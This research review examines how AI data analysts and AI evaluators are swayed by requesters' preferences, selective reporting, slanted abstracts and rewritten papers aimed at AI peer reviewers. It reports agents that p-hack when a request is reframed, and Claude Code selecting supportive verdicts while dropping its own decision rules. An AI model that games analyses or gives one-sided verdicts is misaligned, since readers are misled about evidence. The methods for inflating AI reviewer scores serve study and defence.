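An AI agent that refuses a direct request for a preferred result may still comply with an indirect one. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, where p-hacking means trying analyses until one gives a significant p-value. A software page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, describes 640 sessions in which Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex analysed data from four published papers that had found no effect. Balani and Panda (2026) summarise the main result in *Reporting Under Pressure*. Both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and refused an explicit request for significant results as scientific misconduct. When asked instead to report uncertainty by finding an upper bound, they searched systematically through the many possible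 combinations of analytical choices.

The agents may have agreed because reporting how far an estimate varies across reasonable methods is good practice. But they were asked to report only the most significant result, which hides the variation readers need to see. Whether they refused seems to have depended more on how the request sounded than on what they would have to do.

The package page on PyPI also gives an example in which the true effect is zero. The dataset allows 25,920 defensible specifications, and a search through 1,000 of them produced a p-value of 0.001. On fresh data with no effect, the same search had about a 64% chance of finding a result at least as significant.

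A requester can also influence the result before the analysis starts, if a language model produces the data. Baumann and colleagues (2025), whose work Balani and Panda summarise, had 18 models repeat 37 annotation tasks from published social science studies. In these tasks, the model acts as an evaluator by labelling texts, and researchers then run statistics on the labels. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt changed the labels enough to flip statistical conclusions. Some choices led to findings of effects that did not exist, while others hid real effects, reversed their direction or distorted their size.

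Small labelling differences can change a study's conclusion because the datasets are large. Suppose 10% of the posts from each of two groups are hostile, and a researcher has 5,000 posts from each group. With one prompt, the model labels both groups correctly. With another, it mistakes some of one group's slang for hostility and labels 12% of that group's posts hostile. The two-point difference is statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.001, even though the groups are equally hostile. A requester who tries both prompts and keeps the one with the more interesting result has steered the conclusion. Using a model with no sycophancy would not prevent this, because the requester never told the model what they wanted.

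### Stating a belief and asking for support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested how openly a requester has to ask for a preferred result before it affects the analysis. Four models analysed three datasets in 4,946 runs, under five versions of the instructions. One version described the hypothesis as implausible, one described it neutrally, and one described it as plausible. The fourth asked for supporting analyses within conventional practice, and the fifth openly encouraged p-hacking.

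Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible changed the conclusions only modestly, but instructions to search for support changed them much more. The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher under the most confirmation-seeking instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points in a dataset on television news and political views and by 66 points in a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers. In that trial and in a dataset on football referees, the instructions to search also led to lower p-values, so the requester's preference affected the analysis as well as the write-up.

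A separate model checked the runs for faulty methods and rejected 23% of those with neutral instructions and 57% of those whose instructions openly encouraged p-hacking. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap in results between the two sets of instructions but didn't close it, because an agent can often reach the preferred conclusion by a method that an auditor would accept.

The sizes of the gaps are a little surprising, because Asher and colleagues found that results moved further when the research design left more room for choice. Here the largest gap came from a randomised trial, and the smallest from the television dataset, which required difficult choices about variables, weights and survey years. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the strength of the underlying effects may explain the difference.

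The weak influence of a stated belief fits evidence from other tasks. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Furtmann and Gerard (2026) had models review excerpts from research methods. The models did not falsely reassure users who asserted confidence or authority, and more often erred by recommending changes to sound methods. In *SWAY*, which tested questions of opinion and preference, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that hints worded as commands swayed models most consistently. Stated beliefs also had an effect there, especially when the user sounded certain, but those questions had no data to constrain the answer.

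### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* that a requester's preference can also change the verdict with little change in the estimates. They had Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already tested on the same survey data.

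Each agent completed 20 runs with neutral instructions. Another 20 runs used instructions that described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces such support. A final 20 used instructions to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. In every run, the agent wrote a plan, ran its analyses, saved a table of estimates and wrote a conclusion.

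With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. It did so in 5 of 20 after the statement of belief, a difference that could easily be chance, and in 18 of 20 after the instruction to select. But the average share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% with neutral instructions to 26.0% with the instruction to select. That rise could also be chance, although 20 runs are too few to rule out a modest real shift. Even with the instruction to select, about three-quarters of the estimates in an average run gave the hypothesis no significant support.

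The change was mostly in Claude Code's use of decision rules. A typical strict rule counted the hypothesis as supported only if at least four of six estimates were negative with p-values below 0.05. With neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's plans contained an explicit rule and 10 of its conclusions quoted one. With the instruction to select, 8 plans contained a rule but only 2 conclusions quoted one. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code mostly avoided rules instead of relaxing them, and they found only three runs that loosened the standard. In one, Claude Code decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects in the predicted direction amounted to support.

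Based on their counts, leaving the rule out of the plan appears to be only part of the explanation. With neutral instructions, none of the 11 plans with a rule ended in a verdict of support. With the instruction to select, 18 runs ended in support. Only 12 runs had no rule in the plan, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must also have ended in support. Including a rule in the plan did not prevent supportive verdicts when the agent could ignore the rule in its conclusion.

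Codex's conclusions barely changed. It concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 3 runs with neutral instructions, 4 after the statement of belief and 5 after the instruction to select. None of the plans it wrote under neutral instructions contained an explicit rule, so the absence of a rule doesn't by itself make an agent easy to sway. The instruction to select may have somewhat influenced its methods. The share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

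Alizadeh and colleagues compared the 24 human teams most opposed to immigration with 24 teams whose views were in the middle. The opposed teams' average estimate was slightly more negative (−0.013 standard deviations versus −0.001), but two teams in each group declared the hypothesis supported. Claude Code's average estimate, by contrast, hardly changed when its instructions gave it a similar belief, going from −0.008 to −0.007. Researchers disagree about how much prior beliefs affect human analysts. Bertran and colleagues cite the original study of the 73 teams as finding only a weak association with results, while Alizadeh and colleagues rely on a later reanalysis by Borjas and Breznau, which found that ideology influenced the choice of method.

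Nobody told the human teams to select supportive results, so the comparison doesn't show that people would have resisted such an instruction. People also don't always base their conclusions strictly on their estimates. Across the 73 teams, the share of supportive test results explained only about a third of the variation in conclusions.

Whether a requester's preference affects the estimates or the verdict probably depends on what the agent must submit. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a single finding, so the agent could discard every analysis that didn't support the preferred result before reporting. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code saved an average of 53 estimates per neutral run. With so many results visible, the agent could most easily be selective in its summary.

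The verdict can mislead anyone who later reads that the data support the hypothesis without having seen the instruction to select supportive results. A lawyer's brief is also one-sided, but its readers know who paid for it. Claude Code did only what it was told, and the verdict does not deceive the requester, who asked for a one-sided selection. The result is also consistent with claim 2, because the instruction is part of the task T in V = f(T, D, P), and claim 2 does not say that the verdict stays the same when the task changes.

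### When the numbers are already fixed

An evaluator often receives finished statistics instead of raw data, so it can't choose the method or change the estimates. Balani and Panda tested what a preference can still do in that situation. They wrote summaries of four imaginary studies:

- a real effect, large and consistent;
- a confounded result, where an apparent difference disappeared after the analysis accounted for the length of the responses;
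- a well-powered null, with no effect and enough data to be confident of that;
- an underpowered null, with no significant effect but only 24 observations, too few to rule one out.

They paired each summary with each of four instructions, which asked for a neutral description, complete honesty, brutal criticism that looked only for weaknesses, or a persistent search for signs of significance. None asked for a false statement. A model answered each of the 16 combinations 30 times, and a language model acting as judge compared the 480 answers with the correct interpretation. The table shows the percentage of answers whose factual conclusion the judge considered wrong.

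| Data | Neutral | Honesty | Harsh criticism | Search for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real effect | 0 | 0 | 97 | 3 |
| Confounded result | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Well-powered null | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Underpowered null | 3 | 13 | 70 | 100 |

The abstract says the errors were concentrated in the two cells with error rates of 97% and 100%, which contain 59 of the 88 errors. It doesn't mention another 21, which came from harsh criticism of the underpowered null. Asking for complete honesty didn't help with the summary of the underpowered null either. There were 4 errors in 30 answers with that request, compared with 1 under the neutral instruction, a difference that could be chance.

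The 100% figure is disputable. The requester wanted a positive interpretation, but most of the answers declined to give one and correctly pointed out the small sample. The scorer marked them wrong because they went on to call the result a clean or credible null, which 24 observations cannot establish and the requester had not asked for. A separate check found that only 5 of the 480 answers made a result look better than the data warranted. Even if all five came from the 120 answers to the instruction to search for significance, that instruction produced a flattering interpretation only about 4% of the time, although the flip rate on the underpowered null was close to its maximum.

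The 97% figure also depends on a judgement about when a list of doubts counts as a factual error. When told to criticise harshly, the model called the real effect suspect but did not claim it was absent. It cited the sample size, the similarity of the effects across different kinds of task, and the use of the same model to score the results. Some of these could be fair criticisms of a real study, and the model had been told to give only criticism. Such doubts amount to a factual error only if they lead to the wrong overall conclusion, and two careful readers could disagree about when they do.

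The scores should be treated with caution because the scorer gave some answers contradictory marks. It could mark an answer as factually wrong, or as essentially right but different in tone. By definition an answer can't be both, but the scorer was allowed to use both marks. For harsh criticism of the real effect, it marked 29 of the 30 answers as factually wrong and all 30 as different only in tone. It may have used the tone mark to mean that the tone had changed as well, but then it may have applied the factual mark loosely too. Balani and Panda also treat the scorer's output with caution, and they name neither the scorer nor the model they tested. Each row of the table is based on a single summary, so the percentages describe how consistently one model misread four documents and can't be taken as error rates for studies in general.

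None of the 120 answers about the confounded result got the facts wrong. The summary gave a specific, quantified reason to doubt the effect, which may have left the model less room to reinterpret the data. But harsh criticism pushed towards the correct conclusion here, so only the search for significance tested the model's resistance. Harsh criticism still changed the tone of 83% of answers about the confounded result and of every answer about the other three summaries. The search for significance changed the tone of 90% of answers about the well-powered null without causing any factual errors. A reader who skims could therefore get a different impression of the result even when the stated conclusion is right.

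### Whether abler models are easier to sway

Allen and Peterson argue that the models best at analysing data can be the easiest to influence. They distinguish intelligence, the capacity to reach correct conclusions, from integrity, which they define as letting evidence alone determine the conclusion. An analyst who knows more methods has more ways to reach a desired answer, and a model that is good at inferring what people mean may also be good at noticing what they hope for. But a better analyst could also be harder to influence, because it should be better at recognising that a requester's hopes are not evidence.

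One study simulated prices at 50 hospitals over five years to test whether a requester's preferred result changes how models read data. Eighteen of the hospitals merged, which eventually raised prices by 7% to 10% in three departments and had no effect in three others. Fourteen models received the same data with one of three requests. In the neutral request, the requester wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In the other two, the requester wanted to show either that they do or that they do not.

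Asking to show no increase sharply lowered the estimates of four leading models (Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5), while asking to show an increase tended to raise estimates. The phrase "I want to show" sounds like an assignment as well as a statement of belief, which may be why it changed estimates when the statements of belief in the experiments by Bertran and Alizadeh had so little effect.

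The comparison between models is less convincing than the effect itself. Allen and Peterson measure intelligence by how close a model's neutral estimates are to the truth across departments. For integrity, they calculate how far the estimate for each department d falls under pressure to show no increase,

compliance = (N − P) / (N + 0.000001),

where N is the model's average neutral estimate for the department and P its average estimate under pressure. The integrity score is the negative of the average compliance over the six departments, so a model that never moves scores zero. It covers only the request to show no increase.

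This formula can penalise accuracy. Suppose a good model estimates increases of 8%, 10% and 7% in the three affected departments and 0.2% in each of the others. Under pressure, it changes the 0.2% estimates to zero and keeps the others. Its compliance is 0 in three departments and almost 1 in the other three, so its integrity score is about −0.5, although its average estimate fell by only 0.1 percentage points. A poor model that estimates 20% everywhere, then 16% under pressure, gets a better score of −0.2, although its average estimate fell 40 times as far. The leading models' average estimates dropped a lot, so those models were easy to influence. But the formula makes it hard to know whether they were easier to influence than weaker models whose neutral estimates were poor.

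Allen and Peterson find a similar pattern with a nine-point score for the quality of the whole analysis. The best models' scores fell the most under pressure. This measure has a milder version of the same problem, because a model with a low neutral score can't fall as far.

Some data from Bertran and colleagues suggest that a more capable model can be more susceptible to pressure to p-hack. An AI auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs when the instructions were neutral and 48% when they openly encouraged p-hacking. For the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, rejections rose only from 29% to 32%. This evidence is indirect, because rejections count faulty methods rather than changed verdicts, and the auditor was itself Claude Sonnet 4.5.

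Other results don't fit a simple trade-off. Claude Code and Codex both ran leading models in the immigration experiment, yet the instruction to select produced 18 supportive verdicts from Claude Code and 5 from Codex. Gunsilius and colleagues found the reverse order with newer models and a different task: Claude Opus 5.5 reported false effects less often than GPT-6.1-Sol. Differences this large between models of similar ability are unlikely to come from ability alone, and the reversal suggests that neither company's models are reliably more resistant.

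On opinion and preference questions, more capable models may have been less swayed by the user's leaning. Bhalla and Gligorić divide how often a model gives an answer when the user leans towards it by how often it gives that answer when the user leans away, then take the base-10 logarithm. When models chose the better of two responses, the average score was 1.35 for Mistral Large 3 (a 22-fold difference) and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.6 (less than twofold). But the ranking did not consistently follow ability, since on debate questions the small Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model that leaned slightly against the user on average.

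A more capable model probably has more ways to reach the result a requester prefers, but whether it uses them depends on the model and the request. A high score on a neutral benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how a model will analyse data for someone who wants a particular answer.

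## How slanted writing in the submitted document changes a verdict

An evaluator's verdict may depend on how the supplier wrote the document, even when the question is neutral and every number in the document is correct. Authors choose which result to put first, how to describe a difference that missed statistical significance, and what message to end on. Medical researchers call these choices spin when they make a treatment look better than the results show.

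*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) cites manual audits that found spin in 47% to 71% of abstracts from trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis, depending on the field. Some authors swap the main outcome for a more flattering one, draw conclusions that their statistics don't support, or extend a result to patients the trial never studied. Often the spin is just cheerful wording. In *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026), 25 of 71 trials contained spin, and 20 of them used optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant finding "encouraging".

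### One breast-cancer trial, two conclusions

A trial of 400 women with advanced breast cancer compared treatment A with comparator B. The main outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which divides the rate of progression under A by the rate under B, was 0.92, with a p-value of .43. The original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as the comparator. To remove the spin, researchers changed this to "not more effective".

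The trial didn't establish whether either treatment was more effective, so neither phrase quite fits the results. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data were compatible with a rate of progression 26% lower under A, which "not more effective" rules out if taken as an established fact. They were also compatible with a rate 14% higher, which "at least as effective" rules out.

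Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, gave 22 models 30 pairs of cancer abstracts like this one. The pairs came from an experiment on human readers by Boutron and colleagues, *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014). Every trial had failed to find a significant effect on its main outcome. Boutron's team had masked the treatments' names and kept the two versions of each abstract within 25 words of each other. The models answered five questions on a scale from 0 to 10: whether the treatment would benefit patients, how rigorous the study was, how important it was, whether they wanted to read the full article, and whether another trial would be interesting.

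On average, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. In the 2014 experiment, 300 clinicians each read one abstract, and spin raised their rating by 0.71 points, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 1.35. For 21 of the 22 models, the increase was larger than 1.35 points, the top of that interval. The clinicians also rated the trials 0.59 points lower for rigour when the abstract contained spin, which suggests that the writing made some of them suspicious.

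Readers without medical training fall between clinicians and the models. *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) found that spin raised patients' and caregivers' ratings by 1.7 to 2.3 points. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash was 2.50, closer to the patients' than to the clinicians', though the patients read news stories rather than abstracts. There is also little research on how spin affects human readers. A systematic review, *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* (2017), found that only two of 35 reports examined its effect on readers' interpretation.

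The two versions also report somewhat different results, so wording alone doesn't explain the whole gap. The breast-cancer abstract with spin gives the share of patients who benefited clinically (42.2% against 36.1%, not a significant difference). The neutral version omits that figure and adds the death rates, which were slightly higher under treatment A. Another pair, about a test for precancerous changes of the cervix, differs more, because the version with spin leads with a favourable result in women with mild abnormalities and the neutral one gives the nonsignificant result for everyone. An evaluator that responds to such differences is partly responding to evidence, so the experiment isn't a pure test of claim 2. However, the clinicians read the same abstracts, so the differences in content don't explain why the models moved so much further than the clinicians did.

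### Detecting slant and resisting it

Yun and colleagues also asked the models whether each abstract contained spin. Half the abstracts did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time; the models averaged 67%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, but its benefit ratings still rose by 2.50 points when spin was present. GPT-4o Mini was right 85% of the time, and its ratings rose by 3.57 points, more than the average model's.

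The detection prompt defined spin and told the model to look for it, whereas the benefit-rating prompt did not mention spin and required a number with no explanation. A model that could recognise spin therefore had no step in which to do so when rating benefit. A good score on a detection test is thus weak evidence that an evaluator will discount slanted writing in its ordinary work. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports 95.8% accuracy on 60 reference abstracts, but only for detection.

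The average gap fell from 3.38 to 1.14 when the prompt asked each model to decide whether the abstract contained spin before rating the treatment. Telling the model the correct answer about spin reduced the gap to 1.94, and supplying the model's own earlier answer reduced it to 2.59. All these prompts also told the model to treat an abstract with spin more sceptically, so some of the improvement may come from models lowering their ratings because of that instruction. One small medical model, AlpaCare 7B, overcorrected and rated the treatments 1.29 points lower when the abstract contained spin.

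The remedies were less effective on a second set of 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, for which GPT-4o had written the neutral versions. The usual prompt produced a gap of 1.99 points on this set. The correct label cut the gap to 1.05, but the models' own labels, which were right only 60% of the time, left it at 2.00.

Spin also carries over into summaries. The 22 models rewrote the original 30 pairs in language for a ten-year-old, and three models then rated the treatments from those summaries alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap was 2.47 points, almost the same as for the abstracts themselves. An operator therefore can't expect to remove the slant by having one model summarise documents before another judges them.

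All 22 models date from before 2025, so these numbers are history and may not describe current systems.

### When the question has a definite answer

Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, found that the numbers in an abstract can offset a slanted conclusion. They asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had succeeded, when 104 of the trials had missed their main outcome. The best model, o1, was right 92% of the time when it saw only the conclusions and 97% when it saw the title and full abstract.

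When given only the conclusions, o1 classified ten failed trials as successful, but it did not make this mistake when given the full abstracts. In six of these trials, the conclusions never mentioned the main outcome. One promoted an improvement in a subgroup, and another listed good and bad results without identifying the main one. The last two named the better treatment without spin, but o1 mistook it for the new one.

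Both experiments tested GPT-4o, in slightly different versions. It classified 93% of the full abstracts correctly in the experiment by Koechli and colleagues, although spin had raised its benefit ratings by 3.13 points in the one by Yun and colleagues. Koechli and colleagues asked whether a trial met its main outcome, which the text can answer, while Yun and colleagues asked whether the treatment would be beneficial, which leaves more room for the author's tone. The comparison is loose because Koechli and colleagues sampled trials at random instead of choosing ones with spin. They examined ten correctly classified trials that had missed their main outcome, and seven of these reported the failure plainly in their conclusions.

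### Rewritten abstracts in peer review

More recent evidence comes mainly from peer review, where the evaluator reads a whole paper and makes an open-ended judgment of its merit. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, took 80 papers that two conferences had rejected and changed only the abstracts, about 3.5% of the text. Software produced several rewordings of each abstract, had an AI reviewer score the paper with each one, and kept the version that scored highest. Some rewordings had to preserve the original meaning, some were written anew from a summary of the paper, and some overstated its contribution. The process took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

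A rewrite counted as a success when it raised the average of eight AI reviews by a statistically significant amount. At least one of the three kinds of rewriting succeeded for about 38% of papers, and for more than half of those that the AI reviewer had first marked "reject". In the successful cases, ratings on a 10-point scale rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

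These figures need some adjustment. Three attempts at a 5% significance test would produce a success by chance for up to 14% of papers (1 − 0.95³), so the success rates should be compared with a baseline above zero. The rating gains cover only the successful papers. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average gain across all papers would be about half a point if the ratings of the other 62% did not change. Papers with unusually low first scores also tend to score higher on a second reading even without any changes, which may explain part of the higher success rate among rejected papers.

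Averaging repeated reviews, the usual way to reduce noise, offers little protection against slanted writing. Two of the three kinds of rewriting made the eight reviews of a paper agree more closely, so the inflated rating also looked more reliable.

Li, Zhang and colleagues optimised abstracts against the two smaller models, then had two stronger models, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, review the results. The abstracts generally succeeded less often with the stronger models, although the gains in successful cases were about as large. They did not optimise abstracts against the stronger models directly, which might have worked better. All the reviewers ran with a low reasoning budget.

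Longer papers may be harder to inflate this way. In 20 *Nature Communications* papers, whose abstracts made up only about 1.5% of the text, the most effective kind of rewriting succeeded 20% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT 5.4 Mini, where 5% is one paper and about what chance would produce.

### How the experiments kept the science the same

Only the abstract was rewritten, so the methods, data and results stayed the same, but the abstract's claims may have changed. For the version meant to preserve meaning, the same model rewrote the abstract and checked whether its meaning had survived. Li, Zhang and colleagues define an acceptable rewrite as one that expert reviewers would rate about the same as the original, but they assumed their rewrites met this standard, and the check didn't measure it. The overstated version changed the claims on purpose, and a careful reviewer should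 have marked it down for claiming more than the paper showed.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) examined 91,953 AI rewrites of abstracts. The rewrites stayed close to the originals in overall meaning but lost some of the numbers and capitalised terms, and how much they lost varied by model.

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) rewrote papers more extensively but under stricter limits. Their system could not change tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results. It could rephrase the methods and analysis if the facts stayed the same, and it could freely rewrite the introduction, discussion and similar sections as long as it added no unsupported claims. It revised each paper over several rounds in response to AI reviews. Ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points across three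 reviewer models, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings rose most (1.47 points) and GPT-5-mini's least (0.91).

Revision can produce some of that gain without any intent to game the reviewer. On a subset of papers, an AI agent that repeatedly revised the whole paper without that aim raised Claude Sonnet 4's ratings by 0.90 points, compared with 1.53 for the full system.

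### Smaller effects on newer reviewers

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the effects were smaller and less consistent. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote 120 conference submissions in contrasting versions, for instance one with more assertive claims of novelty and another with more cautious claims. Five AI reviewers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the rewritten papers. The rewriting models were told to preserve the science, but automatic checks covered only parts such as citations, equations and code, so this experiment controlled the content less strictly than the one by Yang and colleagues.

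Emphasising favourable comparisons already in the paper raised ratings by 0.29 points on average, and playing down those comparisons lowered ratings by 0.30. Assertive claims of novelty raised ratings by 0.19 points, while cautious ones lowered them by 0.35. More sophisticated vocabulary made almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 5 tended to lower its rating whether the rewrite made the paper sound stronger or weaker.

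GPT-5-mini reviewed papers in both experiments. Its ratings rose by 0.91 points in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. In the newer one, a rewrite combining all the favourable changes raised them by 0.47 points when Opus 4.8 did the writing and 0.12 when GPT-5.5 did. Since the reviewer was the same, at least part of the difference must come from the papers or the rewriting, rather than from newer reviewers being more resistant. Only Yang and colleagues searched over many rounds for changes that raised the reviewer's ratings.

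Newer reviewers' ratings can also change substantially, depending on which model rewrites the papers. After Opus 4.8 revised the papers, reviewed them and revised them again, the share that GPT-5.5 rated 6 or higher rose by 20.8 percentage points. When GPT-5.5 revised them instead, the share fell by 6.7 points.

### Whether clearer writing deserves a higher score

A reviewer that gives a better-written paper a higher score may be judging correctly, since authors are supposed to write clearly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept part of this objection in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*. They note that if a score changes while the content stays fixed, the evaluator is sensitive to presentation, but the change alone does not distinguish clearer writing from manipulation. It also does not show that a conference would have decided differently.

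Separate scores help distinguish the two. Conference review forms typically have separate scores for presentation, soundness (whether the methods are valid and the evidence supports the claims) and the size of the contribution. If a rewrite only made the paper clearer, the presentation score should rise most. But Li, Zhang and colleagues found that soundness and contribution rose more than presentation. In the experiment by Li, Wang and colleagues, changes in most reviewers' overall ratings also followed changes in soundness and contribution, and had little to do with presentation.

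Clarity surely affects soundness when a methods section is confusing, because nobody can judge a method they don't understand. But it is a less convincing reason for a higher soundness rating when only the abstract has changed and the reviewer has the full method, and it can't excuse higher ratings for abstracts that overstate the contribution. The rewritten abstracts were also no more fluent than the originals when fluency was measured by how predictable the text is to an old language model, though this is a poor stand-in for clarity.

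The results of Yang and colleagues are harder to attribute to clearer writing, because polishing sentences and tidying tables helped less than changing how a paper described its own significance. In one case, a reviewer objected that a paper used only two datasets. After a revision described the same datasets as complementary, the reviewer counted them as a strength, and the rating rose from 3 to 6. The evidence still mattered to some extent, since ratings for papers with concrete gaps in their experiments levelled off at about 5.0 to 5.5, around the borderline for acceptance.

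The clarity defence also has trouble explaining why reviewers gave cautiously worded papers lower ratings. A sentence that limits a claim to what was tested can be just as clear as a bolder one, and is often more accurate. Li, Wang and colleagues also tried a stricter prompt, in which they told reviewers not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Average ratings of the rewritten papers fell by 1.36 points, but the average gap between the favourable and unfavourable versions did not shrink, measuring 0.27 points under the standard prompt and 0.34 under the strict one.

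## When an evaluator can and cannot tell what was left out

A careful enough reader can still find the facts in a document with slanted wording. But if whoever supplied it left facts out, even careful reading may not reveal the omission, because the document can look exactly as it would if those facts did not exist. This limit applies to people as well as machines, and better reasoning doesn't remove it.

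### Two situations, one submission

Let θ be the true state of the world (say, whether the sleep supplement works), S the material the supplier submits, and K everything else available to the evaluator, including its instructions. Apart from random noise, the verdict V depends only on S and K. If the supplier submits the same S in states θ₁ and θ₂, and K is also the same, then

Pr(V = yes | θ₁) = Pr(V = yes | θ₂).

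Suppose the right verdict is yes in θ₁ and no in θ₂. An evaluator that answers yes with probability *p* in both is wrong with probability 1 − *p* in θ₁ and *p* in θ₂, so its two error rates always add up to 100%. Making it stricter or more lenient lowers one error rate and raises the other by the same amount.

More often, the submissions in the two states are similar but not identical. Information theory covers this case with the data-processing inequality. The state of the world produces the full data D, the supplier takes S from D, and the evaluator computes V from S. If each step depends only on the one before it, then

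I(θ; V) ≤ I(θ; S) ≤ I(θ; D),

where I(θ; X), the mutual information, is the average reduction in uncertainty about θ from learning X, measured in bits. A more capable evaluator can extract more of the information in S, but it can't recover information that was only in D.

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, apply this principle to language-model evaluators. In one example, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information. An evaluator that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

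On a larger set of labelled claims, three evaluators had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound claims) of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source text and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Guessing would score 0.5. The best evaluator without the source did worse than the worst one with it, although the models' prices differed at least tenfold. Most of the numerical predictions Kumar and colleagues drew from their broader theory failed, so the measurements are better evidence of how much a missing source matters in practice than the theory is.

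An evaluator may not need the whole source text, though. In another of their experiments, an evaluator given only the most relevant 11% of the text kept 98% of its ability to find errors. An omission matters only if the missing material would help distinguish cases that deserve different verdicts.

### What gets around the limit

The equality above may not hold if S or K differs between the two states. S may differ because the supplier was careless. For example, a Table 4 with no Table 3, or a mention of "secondary outcomes" that never appear, shows that something is missing.

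K may differ because the evaluator has independent access to the facts, for example through a public registry of trial plans or the raw data. Background knowledge of this particular trial, perhaps from a conference talk in the training data, could also reveal what was left out. General knowledge is less useful. A model may have learned that sleep trials usually measure many outcomes, but it would have learned this whether or not the supplement works. This can give the evaluator reason to doubt a one-row table without revealing what the other rows contained.

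Knowing how the supplier chose the material also lets the evaluator work out how often each state would produce the submission, and therefore how confident to be. The evaluator still can't distinguish two states that produce the same submission.

### The sleep trial, worked through

To calculate what an evaluator should conclude from the sleep trial, with its one significant outcome out of 20, assume that:

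- before seeing any results, the supplement is as likely to work as not;
- if it works, it improves all 20 outcomes, and each test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (its power);
- if it doesn't work, each test has a 5% chance of a false positive;
- the test results are independent of one another once it is settled whether the supplement works.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the supplement works divided by its probability if it doesn't. The prior odds here are 1, so a likelihood ratio of L gives a probability of L/(1 + L) that the supplement works.

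| What the evaluator knows | Probability of this if it works | Probability of this if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One outcome was significant, apparently the only one measured | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 94% |
| The supplier chose the best of 20, and it was significant | 1 − 0.2²⁰ ≈ 1 | 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.642 | 1.56 | 61% |
| Exactly one of 20 was significant | 20 × 0.8 × 0.2¹⁹ = 8.4 × 10⁻¹³ | 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.377 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | about 2 in a trillion |

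The supplier submits the same row in the first two cases, so the probability that the supplement works falls from 94% to 61% only because the evaluator learns how the supplier chose that row. About 64% of trials of a useless supplement would produce at least one significant outcome, so a single significant outcome is weak evidence that the supplement works. The full table would settle the question almost completely and so convey nearly 1 bit, compared with about 0.21 bits under a policy of reporting only the best outcome.

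An evaluator often won't know how many outcomes there were. If it thinks 1 and 20 are equally likely, the evidence has a probability of (0.80 + 1)/2 = 0.90 if the supplement works and (0.05 + 0.642)/2 = 0.346 if it doesn't. The probability that the supplement works is then 72%.

The near-zero figure in the last row depends heavily on assuming that a working supplement improves all 20 outcomes. Suppose instead that it improves only one, and nobody knows which. Exactly one significant result could then mean that the test detected the real effect and the other 19 found nothing (0.8 × 0.95¹⁹ = 0.302), or that it missed the real effect and one of the others gave a false positive (0.2 × 19 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁸ = 0.075). These add up to 0.377, the same as for a useless supplement, so the full table leaves the probability that the supplement works at 50%. If the researchers had named that one outcome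 in advance and it was the significant one, the likelihood ratio would again be 16 and the probability 94%.

Real sleep outcomes also tend to be correlated, since people who fall asleep faster often sleep longer. If all 20 outcomes always agreed, they would amount to a single test. Choosing the best would then leave the probability at 94%, and no table could have just one significant result.

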